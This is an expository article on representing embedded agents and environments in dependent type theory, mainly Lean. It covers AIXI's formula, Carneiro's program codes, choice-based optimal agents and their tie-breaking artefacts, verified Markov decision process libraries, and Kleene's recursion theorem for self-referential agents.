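# Representing embedded agents and environments in dependent type theory

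## Agents inside their environments, and the parts of type theory needed to describe them

An embedded agent is part of the environment it acts on and models. Robots and people are embedded agents, because the machinery that does their thinking is subject to the same physics as the room around them. Most mathematical theories of rational choice instead describe an agent that is outside its environment, receives information from it and sends actions back. Developing a theory of embedded agents is one of the main projects of agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research that studies agency mathematically.

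Some of that theory is exact enough for a machine to check. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs in a formal language, and the proof assistants Lean, Agda and Rocq (formerly Coq) all use a dependent type theory as that language. To prove a theorem about an agent in one of them, someone must first decide what kind of object an agent is. It could be a function, a program, a sentence of a logic, or a machine that consults an oracle. This choice determines which theorems they can state.

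### The agent outside and the agent inside

The usual model of an agent and its environment consists of two functions that take turns. The policy takes the history of actions and observations and returns the next action. The environment takes that history and the latest action, and returns an observation and a reward, a number the agent tries to make large. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game that takes in button presses and outputs pixels. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might be, and because he isn't in the game, he never has to think about himself.

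The standard formal version of Alexei is AIXI, an idealised learning agent due to Marcus Hutter. At step $k$, with the last step at $m$, it chooses

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Here $q$ ranges over the programs that would make a universal computer $U$ respond to the actions $a$ with exactly the observations $o$ and rewards $r$. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length, so shorter programs count for more. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might return and take the best action at each of the agent's turns. AIXI cannot be one of the programs $q$, because it is uncomputable. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal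 Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because its policy is fixed and nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite it.

Emmy, Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agent, is part of her environment. She has no function to optimise, and her choice of action is a fact about that environment. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate model of it. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything else, so she and other things in the world can read or change those parts. A large enough world may also contain copies of her, in which case it is unclear whether her choice controls one body or several. She has no clean boundary where inputs enter and outputs leave. Demski and Garrabrant write that nobody can yet describe optimisation for such an agent "without making major type errors", a phrase that has a literal meaning in type theory.

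Joint AIXI, the variant that Wyeth and Hutter study, is a halfway position in which actions are more symbols in the sequence that the agent predicts. This changes which theorems hold. For example, an environment might return every action unchanged as the next percept (an observation together with a reward). AIXI's usual mixture of environments always keeps some fixed share of its probability on this rule, but for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that the joint predictor gives to the correct percepts tends to zero. The proof needs an adversary to pick the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence itself, so the result does not show that the agent behaves badly. They also describe a far more radical proposal, by Orseau and Ring, in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment machine's tape. It seems to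 them to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that they doubt its use as a theory.

### Terms, types and proofs

A type theory is a language in which every meaningful expression, or term, has a type. In Lean, `0 : Nat` means that the term 0 has the type of natural numbers. A function from natural numbers to natural numbers has the type `Nat → Nat`, and the type checker rejects code that applies it to, for example, a list of characters.

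A type theory is dependent when its types may mention values. *The Type System*, in the Lean Language Reference, gives the example `LengthList`, which takes a type and a number *n* and returns the type of lists with exactly *n* entries. A list of two strings belongs to `LengthList String 2`, and Lean rejects it where `LengthList String 5` is expected. This is useful for describing agents because the type of a history can mention the number of steps that have passed.

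Propositions are also types, and a proof of a proposition is a term of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that every number has some property is a dependent function that takes a number *n* and returns a proof that *n* has the property. Nearly everything else in logic, including "and", "or" and "there exists", is defined using inductive types, as the Lean Language Reference's *Basic Propositions* explains.

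The definition of an inductive type lists its constructors, which are the ways of building its elements. The natural numbers have two constructors, `zero` and `succ` (the successor of a number already built), and every natural number is built from these. Lean derives a recursor from the list, a single principle for both proof by induction and definition by recursion. The proposition `False` is an inductive type with no constructors, so it has no elements.

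Lean separates propositions from data by placing propositions in a universe called `Prop`. According to *Propositions* in the Lean Language Reference, any two proofs of the same proposition are interchangeable, compiled code contains no trace of proofs, and, apart from some special cases, a program cannot inspect a proof to decide what data to return. *Notes on Lean* redeclares the natural numbers in `Prop` with the same two constructors, and Lean then immediately proves that zero equals its own successor, because both count as proofs of one proposition. A formalization that needs to distinguish two programs must therefore declare programs as data.

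Every function in Lean's logic is total, which means that it returns a value for every argument of the right type, even when the mathematical operation has no answer. *Functions*, a chapter of the same Lean manual, defines `thirdChar`, which looks up the third character of an array. If the array is too short, compiled code triggers an error, but in the logic the function returns the letter A, an arbitrary placeholder called a junk value. Programmers may also write functions without proving that they terminate, provided the result type is non-empty, but the logic then treats such a function as a black box, so nobody can prove anything about what it computes.

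The kernel is the small program that checks every definition and proof before Lean accepts it. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, the kernel contains no separate test for termination. An earlier stage, the elaborator, rewrites recursive definitions in terms of recursors, and a successful rewrite proves that the function terminates. The official kernel is written in C++, and other programmers have written independent versions in Rust and Lean. No kernel can check whether a definition of "agent" captures what its author had in mind. Such definitions make up the trusted base, which a reader must check by eye.

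Lean adds three mathematical axioms to this core:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a relation divides a type into classes, related elements become equal in the resulting quotient type.
- `Classical.choice`: any type known to be non-empty yields an element, with no indication of which one.

Unlike choice, the other two axioms are compatible with generating executable code, according to *Axioms and Computation* in Theorem Proving in Lean 4. Choice produces data from only a proof that it exists, and Lean requires data defined with it to be marked `noncomputable`.

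### Functions, partial functions and program codes

A function is computable if some program halts on every input with the right output. A partial function may have no value at some inputs, so it naturally describes a program that might run forever. Program code is a program represented as data (a number or a syntax tree) that an evaluator can run.

The standard Lean treatment of computability theory, part of the community library Mathlib, comes from Carneiro's *Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions* (2018). Because Lean's functions are total, Carneiro represents programs that may loop forever with a type called `Part`. An element of `Part Nat` pairs a proposition, which can be read as "this computation halts", with a function that turns any proof of that proposition into a number. The pair exists whether or not the computation halts, and defining it doesn't require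 a procedure for deciding whether it halts.

His programs form an inductive type, `Code`, with eight constructors. Each program works on a single number, and a fixed pairing function packs two numbers into one when a program needs more than one.

| Constructor | What the program does |
|---|---|
| `zero` | outputs 0 |
| `succ` | adds one |
| `left`, `right` | extract the first or second half of a packed pair |
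| `pair c d` | runs both programs and packs the two results |
| `comp c d` | runs `d`, then runs `c` on the result |
| `prec c d` | starts with `c`, then repeats `d` a given number of times |
| `find' c` | searches upward for the first number at which `c` returns 0, perhaps forever |

A function `eval` maps a code to the partial function it computes. A second evaluator, `evaln`, also takes a number called fuel and stops without a result when the fuel is too small, so it always terminates.

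Every code also has a number, so one program can take another as input. Carneiro uses this to prove a fixed-point theorem. If `f` is any programmable rule that takes a code and an input and may produce an output, then there is a code `c` with `eval c = f c`. The program `c` behaves as `f` prescribes for `c`'s own code. An embedded agent that reasons about its own source code needs something like this.

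### Equal functions, unequal codes

Theorem Proving in Lean 4 defines one function that returns its argument *x* and another that returns 0 + *x*. They differ as instructions, but Lean can prove them equal by function extensionality, the principle that functions with the same output for every input are equal. In Lean, this principle is a theorem that follows from the quotient axiom. Definitional equality is a finer relation that holds, roughly, when two functions follow the same algorithm, but the type checker uses it internally and theorems cannot be about it.

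Equal functions can replace each other everywhere, so anything proved about one also holds for the other. The length of a Lean function's source text and its running time cannot be defined as properties of the function, because equal functions can differ in either.

Two different codes can evaluate to the same function. The program `comp zero zero` runs `zero`, feeds the resulting 0 to another copy of `zero`, and outputs 0 again, so its evaluation equals that of `zero`. The two codes are still unequal, because different constructors always build different elements. In Carneiro's paper, `zero` is number 0 and `comp zero zero` is number 5.

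Logicians call the two styles shallow and deep embedding. A shallow embedding represents the objects of study as functions and propositions of the host language. A deep embedding represents them as data and defines their meaning separately, as `eval` does for `Code`.

### Three ways for a formal statement to fail

A statement that takes one clause in English can take pages to encode. An example is "if the input is zero run this program, otherwise run that one." The obvious definition in Carneiro's system, by `prec`, always runs the first program before it gets to the second, so if the first loops, the whole computation loops. Carneiro had to construct the universal evaluator before he could define a proper conditional, which picks one of two codes and only then runs it.

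A formal statement can also be unfaithful, meaning that it is well-formed and perhaps even true but does not mean what the informal version meant. For example, Lean proves that the third character of a one-character array equals the third character of a certain two-character array, although neither array has a third character. Both lookups return the junk value A, and only somebody who knows how the lookup works would see that the theorem does not compare characters in the arrays.

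Some statements are provable for trivial reasons. The halting problem asks for a program that decides which programs halt, and no such program exists. But Carneiro points out that if the halting machines were numbered with even numbers and the others with odd ones, a program could "solve" the problem by checking whether a number is even. A contradictory assumption also makes a statement trivially provable. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* adds an axiom that asserts `False` and derives 2 = 5 in one line. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms behind a proof, so it would expose this one, but it would not expose an impossible hypothesis in the theorem's own statement. A theorem whose assumptions nothing satisfies is vacuous, and the kernel accepts it like any other.

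Unfaithful and trivial statements overlap considerably in practice, because a statement that is suspiciously easy to prove has often lost its intended meaning during formalization.

### One agent, written twice

The following example comes from none of the works named above, and it is small enough to check by hand. An agent receives a number as its observation and has two actions, stay and go. It stays if the number is 0 and goes otherwise. As a function:

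```lean
inductive Action where
  | stay
  | go

def agentF : Nat → Action
  | 0     => .stay
  | _ + 1 => .go

def agentG (n : Nat) : Action :=
  if n = 0 then .stay else .go

theorem same_agent : agentF = agentG := by
  funext n
  cases n <;> simp [agentF, agentG]
```

`Action` is a type with two elements. `agentF` is defined by cases on how the number was built, and returns stay for zero and go for any successor. `agentG` tests whether the number equals 0. The theorem states that the two agents are equal, and its proof compares their outputs for zero and for a successor.

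Now the same agent as a code, with 0 for stay and 1 for go:

```lean
def same   : Code := pair left right
def one    : Code := comp succ zero
def agentC : Code := comp (prec zero one) (pair zero same)
def agentD : Code := comp agentC same
```

`same` unpacks its input and packs it up again, so it returns the input unchanged. `one` always outputs 1. `agentC` packs a 0 together with the observation *n*, then starts from 0 and *n* times replaces the current value with 1, so it outputs 0 if *n* is 0 and 1 otherwise. `agentD` passes the observation through `same` before running `agentC`, so the two agents behave identically.

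This version is clumsier and guarantees less. The type `Nat → Action` ensures that `agentF` always returns one of the two actions, but the type `Code` doesn't ensure that a program halts, or that it returns 0 or 1 if it does. A theorem about agents of this kind therefore has to assume or prove both. In exchange, this version makes it possible to ask some new questions.

One is who can read the agent. An environment that takes the agent as a Lean function must give `agentF` and `agentG` the same reward, because they are the same argument. An environment that takes a code can reward `agentC` and fine `agentD`. The function version errs in the other direction too. Lean's classical logic lets an environment depend on whether the agent *ever* stays after an observation above 1,000, as if it could examine infinitely many cases at once. No program can work that out for codes in general, by Rice's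 theorem, which Carneiro also formalizes: a program cannot decide any non-trivial property of the functions that codes compute. So an environment of this type is blind to the agent's text and clairvoyant about its behaviour, which is a poor model of a physical world with the agent inside it. In the code version reading is ordinary input. By the numbering in Carneiro's paper `agentC` is the number 340,036,333, and the environment could even hand it that number as an observation. (It would go.)

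`agentF` has no running time within the logic. For `agentC`, one can measure the fuel `evaln` needs, which is 1, 2, 10 and 50 for the observations 0, 1, 2 and 3. The fuel rises this quickly, even though the program repeats a trivial step at most three times, because `evaln` fails unless the fuel exceeds every number it has to handle, including packed pairs, which grow fast. `agentD` does extra work but needs exactly the same fuel, since composing programs uses no fuel. Fuel makes it possible to state that an agent answers in time, but a theorem that `agentC` answers within fuel 50 would not faithfully express "it answers within 50 steps".

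Two codes that behave identically can behave differently after the same edit. Suppose an edit removes the outermost `comp` from a code and keeps its first part. Applied to `agentD`, the edit leaves `agentC`, which behaves as before. Applied to `agentC`, it leaves `prec zero one`, a program that treats the raw observation as a packed pair and repeats its step the number of times given by the second component. The number 2 unpacks to 1 and 0, so on observation 2 the edited `agentC` stays, while the edited `agentD` goes. No operation on Lean functions can give different results for `agentF` and `agentG`, because they are equal as functions.

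## An agent that takes the best action, defined with the axiom of choice

The simplest agent to describe always takes the action with the highest expected reward. In Lean, that description can serve as a definition even if nobody knows how to find the action, because classical choice turns a proof that a best action exists into an action. This kind of definition suits AIXI, the best-known reward maximizer, because no program can compute it.

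### AIXI's formula, term by term

AIXI's formula can range over programs or over probability distributions. The second version is easier to formalize, and Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, build it up in stages. The first stage combines all candidate environments into one prediction:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

Here $\nu$ is a candidate environment, and $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ is the probability that it returns the percepts $e_1 \ldots e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1 \ldots a_t$. The weight $w(\nu)$ is the agent's initial confidence in $\nu$. For AIXI it is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\nu$. The probability that percept $e$ follows history $h$ and action $a$, written $\xi(e \mid h,a)$, is the mixture's probability for the percepts in $h$ followed by $e$,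 divided by its probability for the percepts in $h$ alone. Environments that predicted the history badly have little influence on this number.

The second stage gives each action a value, on the assumption that the agent acts optimally afterwards:

$$Q^*(h,a)=\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h,a)\,\bigl[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\max_{b}Q^*(hae,\,b)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over the possible next percepts $e$, and $r$ is the reward in $e$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the total between 0 and 1. The history $hae$ is $h$ followed by $a$ and $e$, and the maximum over $b$ is the value of the agent's best next action. AIXI then picks the action with the highest value:

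$$\pi^{\mathrm{AIXI}}(h)=\arg\max_{a}\,Q^*(h,a)$$

The order of the sums and maxima matters. In *Quantum AIXI*, Perrier (2025) writes the whole recursion on one line and puts the sum over environments before the later maxima. Taken literally, that formula describes an agent that, right after its first action, learns which environment it is in.

A small example (not from either paper) shows the difference. An agent acts for two steps, without discounting, in one of two equally likely environments. In the second step it guesses which environment it is in, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. In the first step it can either look, which gives no reward but reveals the environment, or take a reward of 0.4 and learn nothing. Looking is worth 1 and taking the reward is worth 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so AIXI looks. With the sum in front, taking the reward appears to be worth 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so the agent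 never looks. Lean would accept a transcription of either formula.

Kim and Lee define an optimal policy as any policy that achieves the highest possible value, and then define AIXI as *the* optimal policy in the mixture. If two actions tie, more than one policy can be optimal, so the last line of the definition also depends on an unstated choice between them.

### From a proof to an action

In Lean, classical choice can do that job. The following code defines an agent's decision at a single history, where `q` gives the value of each action:

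```lean
variable {A : Type} [Finite A] [Nonempty A]

theorem exists_best (q : A → ℝ) : ∃ a, ∀ b, q b ≤ q a :=
  Finite.exists_max q

noncomputable def best (q : A → ℝ) : A :=
  Classical.choose (exists_best q)

theorem best_spec (q : A → ℝ) (b : A) : q b ≤ q (best q) :=
  Classical.choose_spec (exists_best q) b
```

The first line assumes that there are finitely many actions and at least one. `exists_best` states that some action `a` is at least as good as every action `b`, and an existing Mathlib theorem proves it in one line. `best` uses the axiom of choice to extract such an action from the proof. `best_spec` states that no action beats the extracted one. Its proof is also one line, because choice guarantees that the chosen element has the required property. The full agent maps a history `h` to `best (Q h)`.

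This is a very good deal for someone who wants to prove theorems. The definition contains no search procedure, so no proof has to reason about one, and the agent's optimality at each step is available immediately. (That a policy which is optimal at each step is also optimal overall takes a separate proof, and it can be false.)

The main drawback is that Lean cannot run this definition. It cannot evaluate `best` even on two actions worth 1 and 2, although it can prove which action `best` returns. Replacing choice with a search through the actions would not be enough, because the values are real numbers, and no program can decide in general whether two real numbers are equal from ever closer approximations to them.

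The other drawback appears when actions tie. If stay and go are both worth 1, we can prove in Lean that `best` returns one of them, but not which one. The axiom of choice doesn't specify which element it yields, and both answers are consistent with it.

### The noncomputable label and real uncomputability

Lean's word `noncomputable` suggests that no program could do what the definition describes, but it means only that Lean cannot generate code from this particular definition. Here is a constant that depends on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers:

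```lean
open Classical in
noncomputable def rh : ℕ :=
  if RiemannHypothesis then 1 else 0

theorem rh_computable : Computable (fun _ : ℕ => rh) :=
  Computable.const rh
```

The definition makes `rh` equal to 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. It needs the label because Lean has no procedure for deciding whether the hypothesis is true. The theorem states that the function returning `rh` on every input satisfies `Computable`, Mathlib's predicate for functions that some program computes. The proof uses the general fact that every constant function is computable. In Carneiro's codes, the program is either `comp succ zero`, which always outputs 1, or `zero`, which always outputs 0. One of these programs is correct, which is enough to satisfy `Computable`, so the proof doesn't have to identify which one.

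The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. A Lean function that takes a code and returns the proposition "this code halts on input 0" needs no label, because the compiler leaves propositions out of the code it produces, even though no program can decide which of those propositions are true.

For agents, this means that the label is poor evidence about what a machine could do, and that the `Computable` predicate can be too easy to satisfy. If an agent lives for ten steps and there are finitely many percepts, then there are finitely many histories, so any policy fits in a lookup table and some program computes it. Such an agent is therefore trivially `Computable`. The predicate is informative only when histories can be arbitrarily long, as they can for AIXI.

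### Two strangers who always agree

Classical choice breaks ties in an unspecified way, but it does so the same way everywhere. This makes some strange theorems provable. The examples in this part are not from any published formalization.

Two players sit in separate rooms, and each names heads or tails. They both win if they name the same side. Neither knows anything about the other, so each player thinks that the other is equally likely to name either side, and both options are worth one half. If both players use `best`, Lean can prove that they always win. The proof rests on this lemma:

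```lean
theorem same_pick {α : Type} {p₁ p₂ : α → Prop}
    (h₁ : ∃ a, p₁ a) (h₂ : ∃ a, p₂ a)
    (h : ∀ a, p₁ a ↔ p₂ a) :
    Classical.choose h₁ = Classical.choose h₂ := by
  have hp : p₁ = p₂ := funext fun a => propext (h a)
  subst hp
  rfl
```

By the lemma, if two properties `p₁` and `p₂` hold of exactly the same things, then choice extracts the same element from a proof that something has `p₁` as from a proof that something has `p₂`. For the players, these properties are "this action is best for player one" and "this action is best for player two".

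The proof has four steps:

1. For each action, the two propositions imply each other, so `propext` makes them equal.
2. The two properties are functions from actions to propositions, and they agree on every action, so function extensionality makes them equal too.
3. After one property has replaced the other, `h₁` and `h₂` are proofs of the same proposition, so Lean treats them as interchangeable.
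4. `Classical.choose` is a function and now has the same argument twice, so it returns the same result.

The lemma still applies if the players have different payoffs, such as a dollar for one and a thousand dollars for the other, because they have the same *set* of best actions.

Whether this counts as coordination depends on how the actions are written down. Two people walk towards each other on a narrow path, one heading north and the other south, and each must step aside. They pass if both step to their own left or both to their own right. If neither has any idea what the other will do, the two options tie. If the actions are formalized as left and right, two walkers who use `best` provably always pass each other. If the actions are west and east, they provably always collide, because making the same choice puts them on the same side of the path.

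Both are correct theorems about the same meeting, but we can't conclude anything about people from either. Listing the axioms they depend on would not reveal the problem, because almost all of Mathlib's theorems about real numbers depend on classical choice.

The same artefact can hide bugs. Policy iteration is an algorithm that repeatedly replaces a policy with one that takes the best-looking action in every state, and stops when the policy no longer changes. If several policies are optimal, a program that breaks ties differently each time could switch between them forever. A version that breaks ties with a fixed choice function doesn't have this problem, because its choices stop changing once the values stop changing. So a proof that this version terminates would not apply to every program that implements policy iteration. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning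 in Isabelle/HOL* (Chevallier and Fleuriot, 2021) avoids the issue with an explicit rule that keeps the current policy if it is already among the best.

`best` depends only on the set of best actions, and *n* actions have only $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets, so a finite table can list the action it picks from each one. If a program can compute the set of best actions at every history, then some program computes the agent. The axiom of choice prevents anyone from running the agent as defined, but it doesn't make the agent uncomputable.

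### When no policy is best

So far a best action has always existed, because there were finitely many actions. An agent that lives forever has infinitely many policies, and there may be no best one. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions, 0 and 1. The agent gets a single, undiscounted reward of $1 - 1/t$, where $t$ is the first step at which it takes action 1. Taking action 1 for the first time at step 2 gives a reward of 0.5, and waiting until step 10 gives 0.9. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that never takes action 1 gets nothing.

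A common way to make a definition total in Lean is to supply a default:

```lean
open Classical in
noncomputable def optimal {P : Type} [Inhabited P]
    (V : P → ℝ) : P :=
  if h : ∃ p, ∀ p', V p' ≤ V p
  then Classical.choose h else default
```

`P` is the type of policies and `V` gives each policy's value. If some policy is at least as good as all the others, `optimal` returns such a policy. Otherwise, it returns the default element of `P`. When policies are functions, Lean's standard default policy returns the default action on every input. If the default action is 0, `optimal` returns an agent that waits forever and gets 0. If the default action is 1, the agent acts at step 1 and gets $1 - 1/1 = 0$. In both cases, `optimal` returns one of the worst possible policies, and Lean gives no warning.

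Choosing one action at a time is no safer. At step $t$, acting gives a reward of $1 - 1/t$, while waiting leaves rewards arbitrarily close to 1 available. If the value of waiting is the least upper bound of those rewards, it is 1, so waiting is the unique best action at every step. An agent that uses `best` on these values never meets a tie or a default and satisfies `best_spec` at every step, but it waits forever and receives no reward.

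Wyeth and Hutter rule such cases out by requiring the utility function, which assigns a number to each whole history, to be continuous. This means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility as precisely as one likes. Formally, for every infinite history $\omega$,

$$u(\omega)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \inf_{\omega' \sqsupseteq\, \omega_{1:n}} u(\omega')=\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_{\omega' \sqsupseteq\, \omega_{1:n}} u(\omega')$$

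where $\omega'$ ranges over the histories that share the first $n$ steps of $\omega$. The waiting game violates this. However long the agent has waited, its history may still turn out to be worth nothing or almost 1, so the two limits are 0 and 1.

There are only finitely many ways to behave during the first $n$ steps, so any sequence of policies whose values approach the upper limit has a subsequence that agrees on longer and longer histories and converges to a limiting policy. If utility is continuous, the limiting policy's value is the limit of the values, so that policy is optimal. Utility in the waiting game is not continuous, because the policies "wait $n$ steps, then act" have values approaching 1 but converge to "wait forever", which has value 0.

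Discounting makes the usual sum of rewards continuous. If a reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $0.9^t$, the best time to act in the waiting game is step 4, which gives a value of about 0.49. A best action can also exist without continuity. If the reward were $1 + 1/t$, utility would still be discontinuous, but acting immediately would be optimal.

In Lean, the cleanest way to use this result is to drop the default and make the definition take the proof of existence as an argument. Then nobody can refer to an environment's optimal policy without first proving that one exists.

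### Repairing the definition

Ties have several possible repairs. One is to fix an order on the actions and take the first of the best. With two actions and rational values it takes one line:

```lean
def firstBest (q : Bool → ℚ) : Bool :=
  decide (q false < q true)
```

This definition runs and returns `true` if `true` has the strictly higher value, and `false` otherwise, including when they tie. Two agents with the same order still coordinate, but the common order is now an explicit assumption, and we can instead state a theorem in which each agent has its own order. The drawback is that a theorem may depend on an order that was meant to be arbitrary.

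Another repair is to return the whole set of best actions. This does not require the axiom of choice, and the coordination theorem no longer follows, because heads and tails are both in the set. But a set is not a policy that someone can place in an environment, and every statement about what the agent does must now refer to all of its best actions or to some of them. Statements about all of them are vacuously true when the set is empty. In the waiting game, "every optimal policy eventually acts" and "every optimal policy waits forever" are both true, because there are no optimal policies.

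An agent can also break ties at random, as Kim and Lee allow in their learning agent, AIQI. A policy must then return a probability distribution over actions. Two players who each toss a fair coin match half the time, which is surely the intended answer in the informal story when the players are strangers.

None of these repairs helps if no best policy exists, but one can instead ask for a policy within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the upper limit. Such a policy exists for every positive margin if values have an upper bound. In the waiting game, a margin of 0.1 allows any policy that acts at step 10 or later. The definition must also specify the environment in which the policy is near-optimal. AIXI is exactly optimal in the mixture $\xi$, but Kim and Lee cite a proof that for any margin below 1/4, no deterministic policy, including AIXI, eventually stays within the margin in every environment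 of a sufficiently broad class.

### Optimal policies in existing proof libraries

Most machine-checked work on optimal policies concerns Markov decision processes, environments in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The standard tool, the Bellman optimality operator, takes an estimate of each state's value and returns a new estimate, which is the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted estimated value of the next state. Applying the operator to two estimates brings them closer together, so it leaves exactly one estimate unchanged, the optimal value.

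*CertRL* (2020), a library for Rocq by Vajjha and colleagues, uses dependent types to give each state its own type of available actions. A policy is a dependent function that returns an action of the right type for each state, so a policy that picks an unavailable action does not type-check. Chevallier and Fleuriot define policies as a set in Isabelle, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic, so they have to prove that the output of each algorithm belongs to the set. They also represent an action by the probabilities of the states it leads to. Two buttons that lead to the same states with the same probabilities are then the same action, and a model needs extra states to give them different rewards.

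Chevallier and Fleuriot define the set of universally optimal policies, whose value is at least as high as every other policy's from every starting state, and prove that it is not empty if the discount factor is below 1. *CertRL* proves that no policy's value exceeds the estimate that the operator leaves unchanged, and that the policy which takes the best action in every state, judged by that estimate, achieves it. An optimal policy therefore exists. *CertRL*'s informal explanation is that there are finitely many policies, partially ordered by value, but this alone doesn't guarantee a best policy. One policy might have value 3 from the first state and 1 from the second, and another 1 and 3, in which case neither is best.

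In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2022) define the optimal value in Isabelle as the least upper bound over all policies, including those that act randomly or remember the past, whereas *CertRL* considers only deterministic policies that depend on the current state. They call a policy optimal if it achieves this bound, and prove that one exists whenever each state has finitely many actions. They also found that a standard textbook by Puterman, in its treatment of one algorithm, assumes without proof that a maximizing rule exists. In *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2026) also prove that near-optimal policies exist, and include a "least argmax", which breaks ties using an order.

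The definitions don't run, but programs are derived from them in steps, with a proof that each step preserves correctness. The programs calculate with rational numbers, which gets slower as the numerators and denominators get longer. So in some experiments a fast, unverified program did most of the calculation, and a verified program ran the last iteration and certified the result.

Work in Lean is less far along. *TorchLean* (2026) includes finite Markov decision processes and proofs that the Bellman operators bring estimates closer together. The library *Formalizing Markov Decision Processes in Lean* lets the user choose between rational numbers, which make every definition computable, and real numbers, which give the standard theory. It does not yet list an optimal policy among its results, but its treatment of value at risk, a measure of how bad an outcome might be, suggests how to define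 one. The library defines a predicate that specifies the correct answer and a separate function that computes an answer, then proves that the function satisfies the predicate. An agent defined this way would have both a readable specification and code that runs.

All of these existence proofs rely on the agent being able to choose its action in each state separately. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz use this to show that the optimality operator is well defined, because with the estimates of later value held fixed, changing the action in one state affects no other state's new estimate. An embedded agent may not be able to choose its actions separately. Suppose (the example is not theirs) that an agent wakes up in a red or a blue room, in an environment that can read its policy. The blue room contains a coin, which the agent can take or leave. In the red room, the agent receives a coin if its policy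 is to leave the one in the blue room. The policy of leaving the coin is worth 1 from the red room and 0 from the blue room, and the policy of taking it is worth 0 from the red room and 1 from the blue room. Neither policy is best from both rooms, so the set of universally optimal policies is empty even though there are only two policies.

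## An agent given as a program code, in an environment that can run it

An environment that contains an agent might run the agent's program to predict what the agent will do. To state this in Lean, we need agents represented as data and an evaluator that the agent and the environment can both use. Mathlib's computability library, which grew out of Carneiro's paper, provides both.

### Numbering histories and actions

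A code takes one number and returns at most one number, but an agent responds to a history. Mathlib's encodable types let numbers represent histories. An encodable type has a function `encode`, which gives each element a number, and a function `decode`, which turns a number back into an element or returns `none` if the number represents no element. Lean builds these functions automatically for pairs, lists and other compound types, so a list of past actions and rewards is encodable if actions and rewards are.

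As Carneiro explains, a library must use the same numbering in every proof, because two numberings may differ by a function that no program can compute. Mathlib also requires that `decode` followed by `encode` be primitive recursive, meaning that a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is known before they start. If every number stands for exactly one element, decoding and re-encoding a number just gives it back (plus one, for technical reasons), which is trivially primitive recursive. The check would therefore accept even the numbering, described earlier, that makes the halting problem trivial, so the choice of numbering is part of the trusted base.

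Real numbers and functions from numbers to numbers have no numbering because there are too many of them. Types that depend on values are awkward. Lists with exactly *n* entries have a numbering for each *n*, but Carneiro left out a general treatment of such families because he saw no compelling use for it. A history is therefore easier to represent as an ordinary list.

### Which functions have programs

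Mathlib's predicate `Partrec` says that a partial function is partial recursive, meaning that one can build it with the same eight operations that the constructors of `Code` represent. A total function is `Computable` if it is partial recursive. Mathlib's *Gödel Numbering for Partial Recursive Functions* connects the predicate to codes with a theorem called `exists_code`:

```lean
Partrec f ↔ ∃ c : Code, c.eval = f
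```

A partial function is partial recursive exactly when some code evaluates to it. The same file proves that only countably many functions are computable, so most policies have no code.

The evaluator `eval` is partial recursive, which makes it a universal machine. The proof uses `evaln`, the evaluator with fuel. Carneiro shows that a primitive recursive function can compute `evaln` from the fuel, the code and the input. To run a code without a limit, a program tries fuel 0, 1, 2 and so on until `evaln` returns a result. An environment can therefore be a single program that runs any agent it is given.

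The environment cannot always tell whether the agent will answer. Mathlib's *Computability theory and the halting problem* proves that, for each input, no program decides which codes halt on it, although a program can confirm that a code halts by running it until it does. An environment can also run two agents given as codes and respond to whichever answers first, by giving both more and more fuel until one returns a result. Carneiro notes that there is no constructive way to do this with two elements of `Part`, because they contain no information about how far a computation has got.

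### How a program gets its own code

An agent can't store its own code as one of its parts. In Carneiro's numbering, every compound code has a larger number than the codes it is built from, so no code contains itself. The fixed-point theorem from the first section, Kleene's recursion theorem, gets around this by having the program rebuild its code when it runs. For any partial recursive function $f$ of a code and a number, it supplies a code $c$ with

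$$\mathrm{eval}\,c\,n = f(c,n)\quad\text{for every } n$$

One can read $f$ as a specification, which says what an agent should do on history $n$ if its code is $c$.

The proof needs one tool, an operation called `curry`. If `d` is a code that expects a packed pair, then `curry d m` is a code that expects only the second half and runs `d` with `m` as the first. A program can carry out this operation on codes. The shortest proof has four steps:

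1. Define $g(x,n)=f(\mathrm{curry}\,x\,x,\;n)$. This function takes a code $x$, fixes $x$'s own number as its first input, and passes the resulting code to $f$.
2. Since $f$ and `curry` are both programmable, so is $g$. Let $d$ be a code for it.
3. Let $c=\mathrm{curry}\,d\,d$.
4. Running $c$ on $n$ runs $d$ on the pair $(d,n)$, which gives $g(d,n)=f(\mathrm{curry}\,d\,d,\;n)=f(c,n)$.

The program $c$ contains $d$, so it can compute `curry d d`, which is $c$. If $f(c,n)$ is the number of $c$, the theorem yields a program that prints its own number.

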